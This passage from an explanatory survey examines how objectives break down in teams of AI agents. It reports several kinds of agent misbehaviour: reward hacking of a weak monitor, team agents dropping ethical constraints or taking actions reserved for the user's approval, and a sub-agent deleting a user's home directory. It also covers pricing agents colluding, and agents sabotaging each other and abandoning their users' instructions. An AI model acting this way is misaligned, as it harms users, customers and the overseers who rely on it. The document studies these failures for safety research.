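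Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. A stronger model is better at finding exploits, but it also needs them less often, because it can do more tasks without them. On a fixed set of tasks, the second effect can be larger, which makes newer models look more honest. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which models that didn't exploit the standard tasks sometimes began to when the tasks got harder, and METR has found something similar. People tend to give stronger models harder work, so a falling exploit rate on last year's tasks is weak evidence about how a new model will behave on the tasks people will use it for.

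## How a common objective is divided among agents

The analysis so far has treated a team as a single agent pursuing R. Each agent in a real team needs its own objective, so someone has to turn R into a separate R_i for each one. Designers can do this through rewards, by deciding how much credit each agent gets in training for the group's result, or through instructions, by splitting the job into parts and describing each part to the agent that will do it. They often leave the instructions to a lead agent. The theory of rewards is older and more exact, but teams of language models commonly divide their work by instruction.

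### Three ways to reward a team

*Credit assignment* means deciding how much reward each agent gets for what the group achieves. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) posed the general question of what each part of a system should pursue so that the whole system does well on a single objective. They had in mind systems such as satellite constellations and communication networks, where no central controller can direct every part. They compared the task to antitrust law, which changes what is profitable so that companies do less damage to the economy when they pursue their own interests. They argued that a designer of artificial agents has more freedom than a legislator because the agents have no prior interests to work around. That was truer of the simple learning programs of 1999 than of language models, whose behavior has already been shaped by earlier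 training.

Suppose two agents each choose one of two sites from which to collect samples. The samples at the first site are worth 10 and those at the second are worth 6. A second visitor to the same site adds nothing. The group's score R is the total value of the sites visited. The designer could reward the agents in three ways:

- A *local reward* pays each agent the value of the site it visits.
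- A *shared reward* pays each agent the group's total.
- A *difference reward* pays each agent the group's total minus what the total would have been without that agent.

| Where the agents go | Group total | Local rewards | Shared rewards | Difference rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both to the first site | 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| One to each site | 16 | 10 and 6 | 16 and 16 | 10 and 6 |
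| Both to the second site | 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

With local rewards, an agent always receives more at the first site, so both agents go there and the group gets 10. With difference rewards, an agent that joins the other at the first site receives nothing, because the group would have had those 10 points without it. It receives 6 for going to the second site, so the agents separate and the group gets 16. Local and difference rewards are the same when the agents are at different sites, and differ only when one agent repeats another's work.

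Shared rewards also favour the total of 16. Their weakness appears in larger groups, where an agent can hardly tell what it contributed.

### What a good reward has to do

Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for an agent's reward. It should be *factored*, meaning that when the agent changes its behaviour and the others don't, its reward rises only if the group's score rises. It should also be *learnable*, meaning that the agent can see the effect of its own actions in its reward.

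Difference rewards are factored for a simple reason. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) writes the reward of agent *i*, with R as the group's score, in a form equivalent to

D_i = R(everyone's actions) − R(everyone's actions except *i*'s)

Agent *i*'s actions do not affect the second term, so when the agent switches actions, D_i changes by the same amount as R.

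A weaker condition requires only that the group's score rise whenever every agent's reward rises. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer warn in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a system can satisfy this condition and still end up with a very poor score. The local rewards in the example satisfy it, because the only move that raises both agents' rewards takes them together from the second site to the first, which raises the total from 6 to 10. But when the agents are apart, the one at the second site can raise its own reward from 6 to 10 by joining the other, which cuts the total from 16 to 10. The condition doesn't cover moves that benefit only one agent, which are the moves self-interested agents make.

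Designers still rely on the stronger requirement that a gain in any agent's local reward never lowers the group's return, and they sometimes assume it without being able to guarantee it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026), for example, uses a teacher's preferences about each agent separately, and its theory assumes that this requirement holds.

Learnability explains why a shared reward can fail even when it is perfectly factored. Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a version of Brian Arthur's bar problem, in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar gets crowded. At six visitors a night, the bar has room for only a quarter of the agents over the week. The best arrangement, which is easy to work out on paper, sends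 six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, making the week worth about 13.2.

One natural rule splits each night's value equally among the x agents who came, so each receives e^(−x/6). A quieter night always gives a higher reward, so the agents spread out evenly. With 24 agents on every night, every night is overcrowded and the week is worth only about 3.1. In the experiment, averaged over 50 runs, this rule did worst and difference rewards reached the optimum. Shared rewards came in between, although the agents used the same learning method, because the effect of each agent's choice was hard to detect among the choices of 167 others. An agent could also calculate its difference reward from attendance on its own night alone, whereas the shared reward required attendance figures for the whole week.

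*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, agents' rewards cannot all be both factored (an action that raises an agent's own reward also raises the common objective) and free of other agents' influence. A difference reward is factored, and other agents usually influence it much less than they influence a shared reward.

### Where difference rewards fall short

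The guarantee covers only changes by one agent at a time. Suppose two agents can lift a heavy crate together for 20 points, or each sort parcels for 3. If both are sorting, the group has 6. An agent that switches to the crate alone can't lift it and loses its 3 points, so neither switches, although switching together would bring 20. The same happens when the agents share a reward, because one agent switching alone lowers the group's total from 6 to 3.

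Agents that talk to one another create another difficulty. Wolpert and colleagues calculate the result "without agent *i*" by removing that agent's actions and leaving everything else unchanged, including what the other agents did in response. This makes the reward easy to calculate, but it gives the wrong answer when one agent's work affects what another does later. Suppose a research agent finds the cause of a bug and tells a coding agent, which fixes it. Deleting the research agent's messages from the record leaves the fix in place, so the research agent gets no credit. Wolpert and colleagues state that their assurance doesn't hold when agents influence one another in this way, as agents in a team of language models do most of the time. The alternative is to run the job again without the agent, or with a different contribution from it, which takes more time and computing power.

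### Moral hazard in teams

Economists studied a related problem before computer scientists did. In 1982 Holmström, who also co-developed the multitask model discussed earlier, analysed *moral hazard in teams*, the temptation to slack when people share the proceeds of joint work and nobody can observe who did what. Suppose four partners split their income equally, and each would need at least $2 to make an extra hour's work worthwhile. If that hour earns the partnership $5, it is worth working, but the partner who works it receives only $1.25. Holmström proved that, under fairly general conditions, no way of dividing the whole income among the partners solves this. He proposed bringing in an outsider who can withhold money, for example by paying nobody unless the team reaches its target.

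The designer of a team of AI agents is outside the team, and rewards in training are only numbers, so each of four agents can receive the full team reward of 5 instead of a quarter of it. This removes an agent's incentive to slack, but the agent can still learn to slack. As *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains, a poor performer in a good team still gets a high shared reward, so training may reinforce what it did, while a good performer in a bad team gets a low reward and may change behaviour that was fine.

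### Errors in the group's score

All of this concerns how well the agents pursue R. A difference reward is factored with respect to whatever score the designer supplies, and its construction does not use U.

In the two-site example, if the second site lies in a protected habitat, a visit there might do enough damage that a designer who knew about it would value the visit at −5. The score still counts it as 6. Difference rewards send one agent to each site as before, so R is 16 but U is only 10 − 5 = 5. Local rewards send both agents to the first site, where R falls to 10 but U is also 10, twice what the designer gets from the agents that coordinate better.

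To see this in general, write R as U plus an error E. The difference reward then becomes

D_i = [U(everyone) − U(everyone except *i*)] + [E(everyone) − E(everyone except *i*)]

Each agent earns its own contribution to what the designer wants plus its own contribution to the error. The agent at the second site earns 6, which is −5 for what the designer wants and 11 for the error. Errors that no agent can affect cancel out, but these were already harmless. If an agent can exploit an error, the error enters that agent's reward at full size, and the reward is designed to make the agent's own effect as easy to see as possible.

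Park's Stanford student project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, reports a result that seems to contradict this. Park trained teams of three small language models to solve programming problems together in a group chat. An even smaller model, the monitor, read the chat and the finished code and gave a score between 0 and 1, which was the only source of reward. It had no access to the tests of whether the code worked. Park compared three ways to divide the monitor's score: giving it to every agent in full, having the monitor grade each agent separately, and *counterfactual credit*, which is related to the difference reward. Counterfactual credit replaces one agent's contribution with a fresh attempt by that agent and rewards the agent with the change in score. Park tested each method on 50 new problems and averaged the results over five training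 runs.

| Credit rule | Monitor's score | Share of problems solved | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Shared score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Separate grade for each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The monitor was easy to fool. Code that failed its tests received an average score of 0.61, against 0.73 for code that passed, and the monitor's explanations listed teamwork and discussion as strengths. Park concludes that counterfactual credit nearly eliminates reward hacking.

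In theory, counterfactual credit shouldn't stop agents from exploiting the monitor's mistakes, because the credit depends on the monitor's score, including its errors. Teams trained with this credit got lower scores from the monitor, so they may have exploited its mistakes less only because they optimised R less. Park's training method multiplies each agent's credit by a measure of how well the whole team did, so an agent whose contribution made little difference to the score hardly changes. With more training, these teams might also learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes, although the gap between their two scores shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 over the second half of Park's training run.

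The evidence is also thin, since the advantage over shared scores in problems solved (0.60 against 0.50) is only about one and a half times its standard error. Replacing one trained agent with an untrained one barely changed the monitor's score, which Park took as little sign of free-riding, but replacing an agent that contributed nothing would have the same effect. The project is best read as a reason to test credit rules on larger models and with better graders.

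### Dividing by instruction

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor divide a job by describing each part in words, much as Anthropic's research system does. Each sub-agent has its own prompt, a short list of permitted tools, and a separate context, so it doesn't see the whole conversation (*MS-Eval*, 2026). It is responsible only for its sub-task. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

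No formula makes an instruction factored, as one does for a difference reward. Whether finishing a ticket serves the group depends on what the ticket includes, and some requirements are hard to put in any one ticket. "Parse dates correctly" can go in the ticket for the date parser, but "treat borrowers fairly" and "recommend little misinformation" depend on every part of the finished product. If the lead agent leaves such a requirement out of the tickets, every agent can complete its own part and the product can still violate the requirement.

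### The AI Organizations experiments

Shen and colleagues, a mostly Anthropic group, published the fullest test of this in April 2026, comparing single agents with teams. They call a team an "AI Organization" if its agents have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. In all 12 of their tasks, business success conflicts with good conduct.

Two tasks involved writing software: the news recommender described earlier and a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The other ten were consulting assignments, each based on conduct that had led a US federal agency to take action against a company or person, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single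 agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and was told to simulate a discussion among them before writing. This makes the comparison fairer, because role-playing alone might otherwise have explained a difference.

Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and, separately, on conduct, meaning adherence to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and counted how many sepsis cases the programs missed or how much misinformation they recommended.

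With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on average than single agents on the business goal and lower on conduct in both kinds of task. On the consulting assignments, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point conduct scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received nearly perfect conduct scores. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. On a request to expand a social media company, for example, single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 6.53 for conduct, while teams averaged 3.41.

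One assignment came from a bank that wanted 25% more profit from consumer loans. The bank noted that poorer households and some minority groups brought in the most revenue, because they refinanced often and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these groups and proposed clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 7 for conduct and 2 for business value. A team of agents proposed using postal codes to find customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000, offering loans designed to be refinanced after 18 months, and holding financial education events to attract borrowers. It scored 2.5 for conduct and 5.5 for business value. Some agents on the team had raised ethical concerns, but in the final proposal these became a plan to document business justifications in case regulators asked.

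Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal found a similar difference. They rated 74 proposals by what would happen if a company followed them, with no credit for careful wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38. Excluding refusals lowered the single-agent average only to 0.70. The automated grader gave the same proposals averages of 0.85 and 0.42, so it may exaggerate the gap. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid members of the public with no particular expertise in ethics.

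### How the constraints disappeared

Shen and colleagues identified two mechanisms in the transcripts. In the first, dividing the task narrowed what each agent thought about. Consulting agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics. A single agent given the whole request always discussed the ethical question.

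The news recommender's brief asked for views, but also required that under 5% of the 50 recommended articles be misinformation. In one run, the team's documentation listed minimising the spread of misinformation as a goal, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which gave articles higher priority the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations. In the matching run, a single agent penalised doubtful articles, and 20% of its recommendations were misinformation, which was still over the limit.

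The ranking formula would make sense in a tool that shows moderators which articles to check first, so the agent may have misunderstood what the list was for. If so, this was partly a failure of coordination, as the researchers say of some of their cases. Someone who checked only the team's documentation would have found nothing wrong. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this general pattern *constraint drift*, in which a constraint still appears in the prompt or the final explanation but no longer governs the action that matters.

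The other mechanism is that agents who noticed a problem failed to change the result. In the consulting teams, agents focused on their own sub-tasks ignored emails that raised concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. Teams also carried on without members who refused, whereas a refusal by an agent working alone means there is no proposal. In the software teams, agents deferred to each other. One agent devised a way of selecting articles that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict.

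Newer models show similar behaviour. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, using models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents delegated sub-tasks, they often dropped, narrowed or broadened a limit set by the person they represented, such as a maximum price or a required approval. In a software release task, the security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The study catalogues the kinds of failure but doesn't estimate how common they are.

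### How general the result is

Shen and colleagues chose tasks that reward bad conduct, and proposals lost points under their business rubric for switching to a more ethical problem. The experiments therefore show that a gap can occur but don't measure how often it does in ordinary work. Team structure had little effect. The researchers tested 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, with various roles and lines of communication, and found no structure that closed the gap.

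Changing the model had a much larger effect. With Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' shortfall in conduct relative to single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting assignments and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task because Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than its predecessor both alone and in teams, and the reduction was the same in each case. Even in consulting, a few Opus 4.5 teams produced proposals with very low conduct scores.

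Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as that of Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models had no consistent gap, but this is only weak evidence that they keep their norms better in teams. GPT-4.1 scored poorly for conduct even when it worked alone, so its score had little room to fall. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams barely functioned. Single agents did better than teams in some scenarios, including the bank loans, when graded against OpenAI's published specification.

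These comparisons also leave open whether delegation itself causes the loss, since the researchers inferred both mechanisms from transcripts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *MasDrift*. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user asks for some work but reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, an agent has to check pending supplier payments and prepare them for authorisation, but no payment may be sent until the user approves. The tools for preparing and sending payments are both available, and nobody tries to trick the agents.

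A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. In hierarchies, where supervisors pass work down to other agents, this rose to 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Networks of equals, where agents hand work to one another, stayed below 1% but completed only 86% of tasks, against 97% for hierarchies. Hierarchies pass the goal down more reliably than the limits on it. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handovers, so the experiment can't show that depth alone caused the increase.

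Xu and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from coordination rather than from the underlying model, but one of their results suggests that the model matters too. A team with a strong lead agent and weaker agents below it took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when every agent was the strong model. Delegation seems to create opportunities to lose a constraint, and better models seem to lose constraints less often. Losing one can cause serious damage. Xu and colleagues recount a case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

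### A catalogue of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, provide the best-known attempt to count what goes wrong in teams of language models. They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure with the help of human annotators and applied it to 1,642 records of teams at work. An early version called one of its three categories "specification issues". The latest version calls it "system design issues", and it accounts for 44.2% of the failures:

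| Failure | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- |
| Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |

The new name fits better because an agent that repeats a step or forgets an earlier message may still be working towards the right objective. Only disobeying the task and disobeying the role directly concern what the agents were supposed to do. Together they account for 13.3% of failures, and even then the written specification could be correct and the agents could have failed to follow it. Citing the whole 44.2% as evidence of misspecification would greatly overstate its share of failures.

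A team of agents can lose a requirement that the user stated clearly. ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles in a software company, had to write a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, but its program used a small fixed list of words. When the researchers rewrote the request to rule out a fixed list, the team produced one again. Clearer descriptions of the agents' roles helped more, raising ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same model and the same user requests. The models in this study are now old, so that figure probably doesn't describe current teams.

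### Keeping the whole objective in view

The simplest remedy is to divide the task less. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that sub-agents tend to help when the parts of a task are mostly independent, but that a single agent often does better when they depend heavily on one another. It adds that division can make failures harder to trace. By this reasoning, the news recommender was poorly suited to having one agent rank articles while others were responsible for keeping misinformation out.

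When a team is necessary, designers can try to preserve the constraints as agents delegate work. Xu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first passes a list of permissions from agent to agent, and each agent may narrow the list but not widen it. This blocked up to 54.5% of required actions and cut task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The second checks every proposed action against the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with every model configuration and lowered completion by only 1.6 points overall. Each restatement of the request can distort it, so checking against the original avoids errors that the latest version may contain.

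This check ties each agent's actions to R instead of to a fragment of it, roughly as a difference reward does in training. It also has the same weakness, which is that it helps less when R itself is wrong. It could have caught the recommender's 88% misinformation, because the brief set a limit of 5%. It would have helped much less with the bank's loans, because the client's own request pointed towards the customers who paid the most in fees.

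## How separate objectives combine into outcomes nobody specified

When a lead agent divides a job, someone can still compare the result with the original request. Agents that belong to different owners, or that do unrelated work on the same computer, often have no common request to compare the result with. Each agent has its own objective R_i, which may look sound to the person who wrote it, but the outcome depends on all the objectives together.

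### Manheim's five failure modes

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) is an early attempt to list the ways multi-agent systems can fail. In its account, every agent pursues a metric that stands in for its goal and relies on a simplified model of the world, which often leaves out other agents or treats them as noise. A multi-agent failure occurs when the actions of others lead an agent that could have done well to damage its own results.

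In *accidental steering*, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, where that agent's metric no longer tracks its goal. Manheim's example is a pair of simple pricing bots on Amazon that drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. For example, if one bot always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more, each round of repricing multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $1 million after 47 rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the rival's price stayed fixed.

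*Coordination failure* means that agents clash even though their goals are compatible. For example, research groups may all value one another's science and still compete for a fixed pool of grants. The effort they put into winning grants then doesn't go into research, and sometimes this loss is larger than the benefit.

*Adversarial misalignment* requires an opponent who understands a victim's metric well enough to steer the victim towards cases where the metric is wrong. For example, a trader can make genuine trades that start a price movement, wait for other firms' trading programs to join in, and profit from the price change.

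With *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent corrupts the victim's evidence instead. A trader might create a false impression of demand by placing orders and then canceling them, or hide real trades by making them privately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar. When the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

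Finally, in *goal co-option*, the opponent controls something the victim runs on or relies on, and directly changes the victim's reward, output or data. Manheim cites an attack that severely reduces a classifier's accuracy by flipping a limited number of labels in its training data.

Spoofing and co-option are mostly security problems, because the designer may have specified the victim agent's objective correctly. Adversarial misalignment involves both security and misspecification, because the opponent exploits an existing gap between the agent's metric and its intended goal. Accidental steering and coordination failure are the closest to misspecification, because they can happen without anyone intending harm.

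### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures by the agents' objectives and by whether the agents are meant to cooperate.

- *Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together.
- *Conflict* occurs when agents have different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
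- *Collusion* occurs when agents cooperate although they were supposed to compete.

A driving experiment tested miscoordination between two versions of GPT-3.5. One had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

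Their examples of conflict include a benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking a little more, and the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. For collusion, they point to German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed for a local market.

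Hammond and colleagues consider Manheim's account helpful for some multi-agent risks but not all. Collusion most clearly falls outside it, because Manheim's definition requires an agent to damage its own results, whereas colluding sellers succeed by their own objectives and harm their customers. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, but greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

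*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) objects that a taxonomy can show that collusion happens but not which rules, information or mixtures of agents are enough to produce it. Pricing is a good setting for studying this because the incentives are simple enough to work out on paper and researchers have run many experiments.

### A pricing game

Suppose two companies each use an agent to set the price of a similar product, and each tells its agent to maximise profit. Every round, each agent chooses a high or a low price. The table gives agent 1's profit, then agent 2's.

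| | Agent 2 prices high | Agent 2 prices low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 prices high | 10 and 10 | 2 and 14 |
| Agent 1 prices low | 14 and 2 | 5 and 5 |

If the two agents play only once, both should choose the low price. A low price earns 14 instead of 10 when the other agent's price is high, and 5 instead of 2 when it is low. Each agent therefore earns 5, although both would have earned 10 with high prices, and customers benefit from the lower prices.

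Repetition changes the calculation because an agent can respond next round to what its rival does now. Suppose each agent charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and then charges the low price forever. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value an agent places today on a unit of profit in the next round. An agent that keeps its price high earns 10 every round, which is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

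An agent that undercuts earns 14 once and 5 in every later round, worth

14 + 5δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good when 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 5δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 4/9. High prices can therefore last if each agent values next round's profit at least 44% as much as this round's. Real sellers easily meet this condition. A company that changes prices daily and discounts profits by 10% a year has a daily δ of about 0.9997.

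Temporary punishment can be enough to sustain high prices. If the agents return to high prices after one round of low ones, undercutting gains 4 now and loses 5 in the next round, so δ has to be at least 0.8. With two rounds of punishment, a δ of about 0.53 is enough. The threat is believable because charging a low price is the best response to a rival that does the same.

Nobody told either agent to collude, and neither objective mentions the other company. But the calculation shows only that high prices *can* last. Charging the low price in every round is also stable, however patient the agents are, because neither can gain by raising its price alone. We can only learn which outcome real agents reach by observing them.

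### What pricing agents do

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave an early answer for *Q-learning*, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in the long run. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This closely resembles the shorter punishments in the example. But such programs need long and costly training, and a competitor can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether companies would use them.

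Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models remove both obstacles. In their main experiment, two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, retaliation or price wars, and no indication that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. A later version of the study found similar results with GPT-5.2.

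Small differences in prompt wording affected the agents' profits. One prompt repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a single company controlling both products would earn. Agents with that prompt also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's recent reasoning with a passage from another run that recommended avoiding a price war, and let it continue. Prices rose substantially, which is stronger evidence than the agents' explanations alone because it shows that changing the reasoning changes the price.

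In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar game with groups of three to eight Claude agents, each buying at the same wholesale price and maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and the group agreed on minimum prices by the third. After the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny. These groups were larger, and collusion is usually harder to sustain with more sellers. Anthropic did not publish the number of runs or the average prices, so the experiment shows that such agents can collude but not how reliably.

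The evidence in Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, is more mixed. Three sellers with a cost of 10 per unit competed over ten rounds, and the cheapest won each sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or the winning price stayed at 15 or above. They tried three prompts, with five runs of each:

| Prompt | Collusive runs |
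| --- | --- |
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, with a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the personality made collusion more common. But if it made no difference compared with the advice alone, all three collusive runs would still fall under the same one of those two prompts by chance one time in six. They also measure collusion by rising prices, which don't establish that sellers were deterred from undercutting, as their formal definition requires. They describe sellers colluding without explicit coordination channels, but each seller in this experiment could message the others every round.

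The newest study, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), explains some of this variation. It placed agents in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up charging close to cost there, although some need millions of periods. The study compared two ways of deploying language models. In one, the agent saw the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. In the other, it saw a summary of its own results and chose probabilities for different prices, which it updated every 25 or 50 periods.

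Consumers kept 15% of the *surplus*, the total difference between what the product is worth to buyers and what it costs to make, when two agents of the first kind competed, and 95% when two agents of the second kind did. The prompts also differed, so the researchers changed one feature at a time in a second market with differentiated products. Having the agent choose probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the rise above competitive prices, and doing both reduced it further. They ran each variation only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

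But hiding rivals' prices from agents does not always prevent high prices. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and raised its prices to follow the rival's. In another run, where both agents saw all prices, one charged the maximum throughout the last 100 periods. The other undercut it by the smallest possible step in a third of those periods and took 66% of the profit, but the first did not retaliate. Prices can therefore stay high without the threat of punishment that sustains them in the textbook account. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and don't claim that these patterns are stable in the sense used in the pricing example.

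It is also unclear how far collusion depends on using copies of the same model. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse how two sellers that rely on one pre-trained model can come to collude, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents. Copies tend to act alike, but this doesn't always favour high prices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the pricing example, could talk to one another and still all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with different pricing programs, so high prices don't require identical agents.

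### When instructions clash

Pricing agents operate in a market designed for competition, but agents on a company's computers may compete only because nobody noticed that their instructions were incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine and did not initially know about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

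The agents quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. An instruction to rewrite software in Rust neither requires nor forbids sabotage, so an agent that takes it literally can treat another agent's work like any other obstacle.

Later models reached truces more often. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The agents that made peace often removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to intervene. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, so their greater ability also let them use force more quickly. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages.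 The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents' truce was not necessarily one their users would have accepted.

Anthropic thinks that agents settle such disputes partly by considering how others will react. The same ability can sustain high prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents in high-price markets often reasoned that undercutting a rival could lead the rival to charge less later, and sometimes rejected a profitable price cut for that reason. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the difficulty of getting agents to cooperate while avoiding collusion and conflict. Training agents to cooperate in general could help when they share a codebase but raise prices when they compete in a market.

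Sometimes the outcome is bad for every agent. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its jobs through by checking the system up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This is a modern case of accidental steering, because checking often is sensible for one agent but disastrous when they all do it.

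### Whose intention counts

Whether high prices count as misspecification depends on whose intentions are the standard, and the owner of a pricing agent is only one of the people whose intentions might be used. By the owner's standard, nothing was misspecified, because the owner asked for profit and got it. If customers are unhappy, that is a conflict of interest between buyers and sellers, which existed long before AI.

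In the terms of Hammond and colleagues, low prices in the pricing example are a conflict if we consider only the two sellers, since both would prefer to earn 10. High prices are collusion if we consider their customers. The market with identical products shows how much the choice matters. High prices there don't stop anyone from buying, so they change only who gets the surplus:

| Whose gains count | Low-price deployment | High-price deployment |
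| --- | --- | --- |
| The sellers | 5% | 85% |
| The consumers | 95% | 15% |
| Everyone together | 100% | 100% |

Switching from low to high prices moves 80% of the surplus from consumers to sellers but leaves the total unchanged, so someone who cares only about the total would see no problem. In the market with differentiated products, high prices also drive some customers away, which reduces the total. Agents that saw their rivals' prices reduced total surplus there by 12.9% from its level at competitive prices, compared with 0.8% for agents deployed the other way.

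Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, build the question "aligned with whom?" into a measure. They count people, companies and AI systems all as agents. For any two agents *i* and *j*, let c be the degree to which their goals conflict in some area of life, from 0 to 1, and let w_i and w_j be how much each cares about that area. The pair's misalignment is

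c × √(w_i · w_j)

and the misalignment of the whole group is the average over all pairs.

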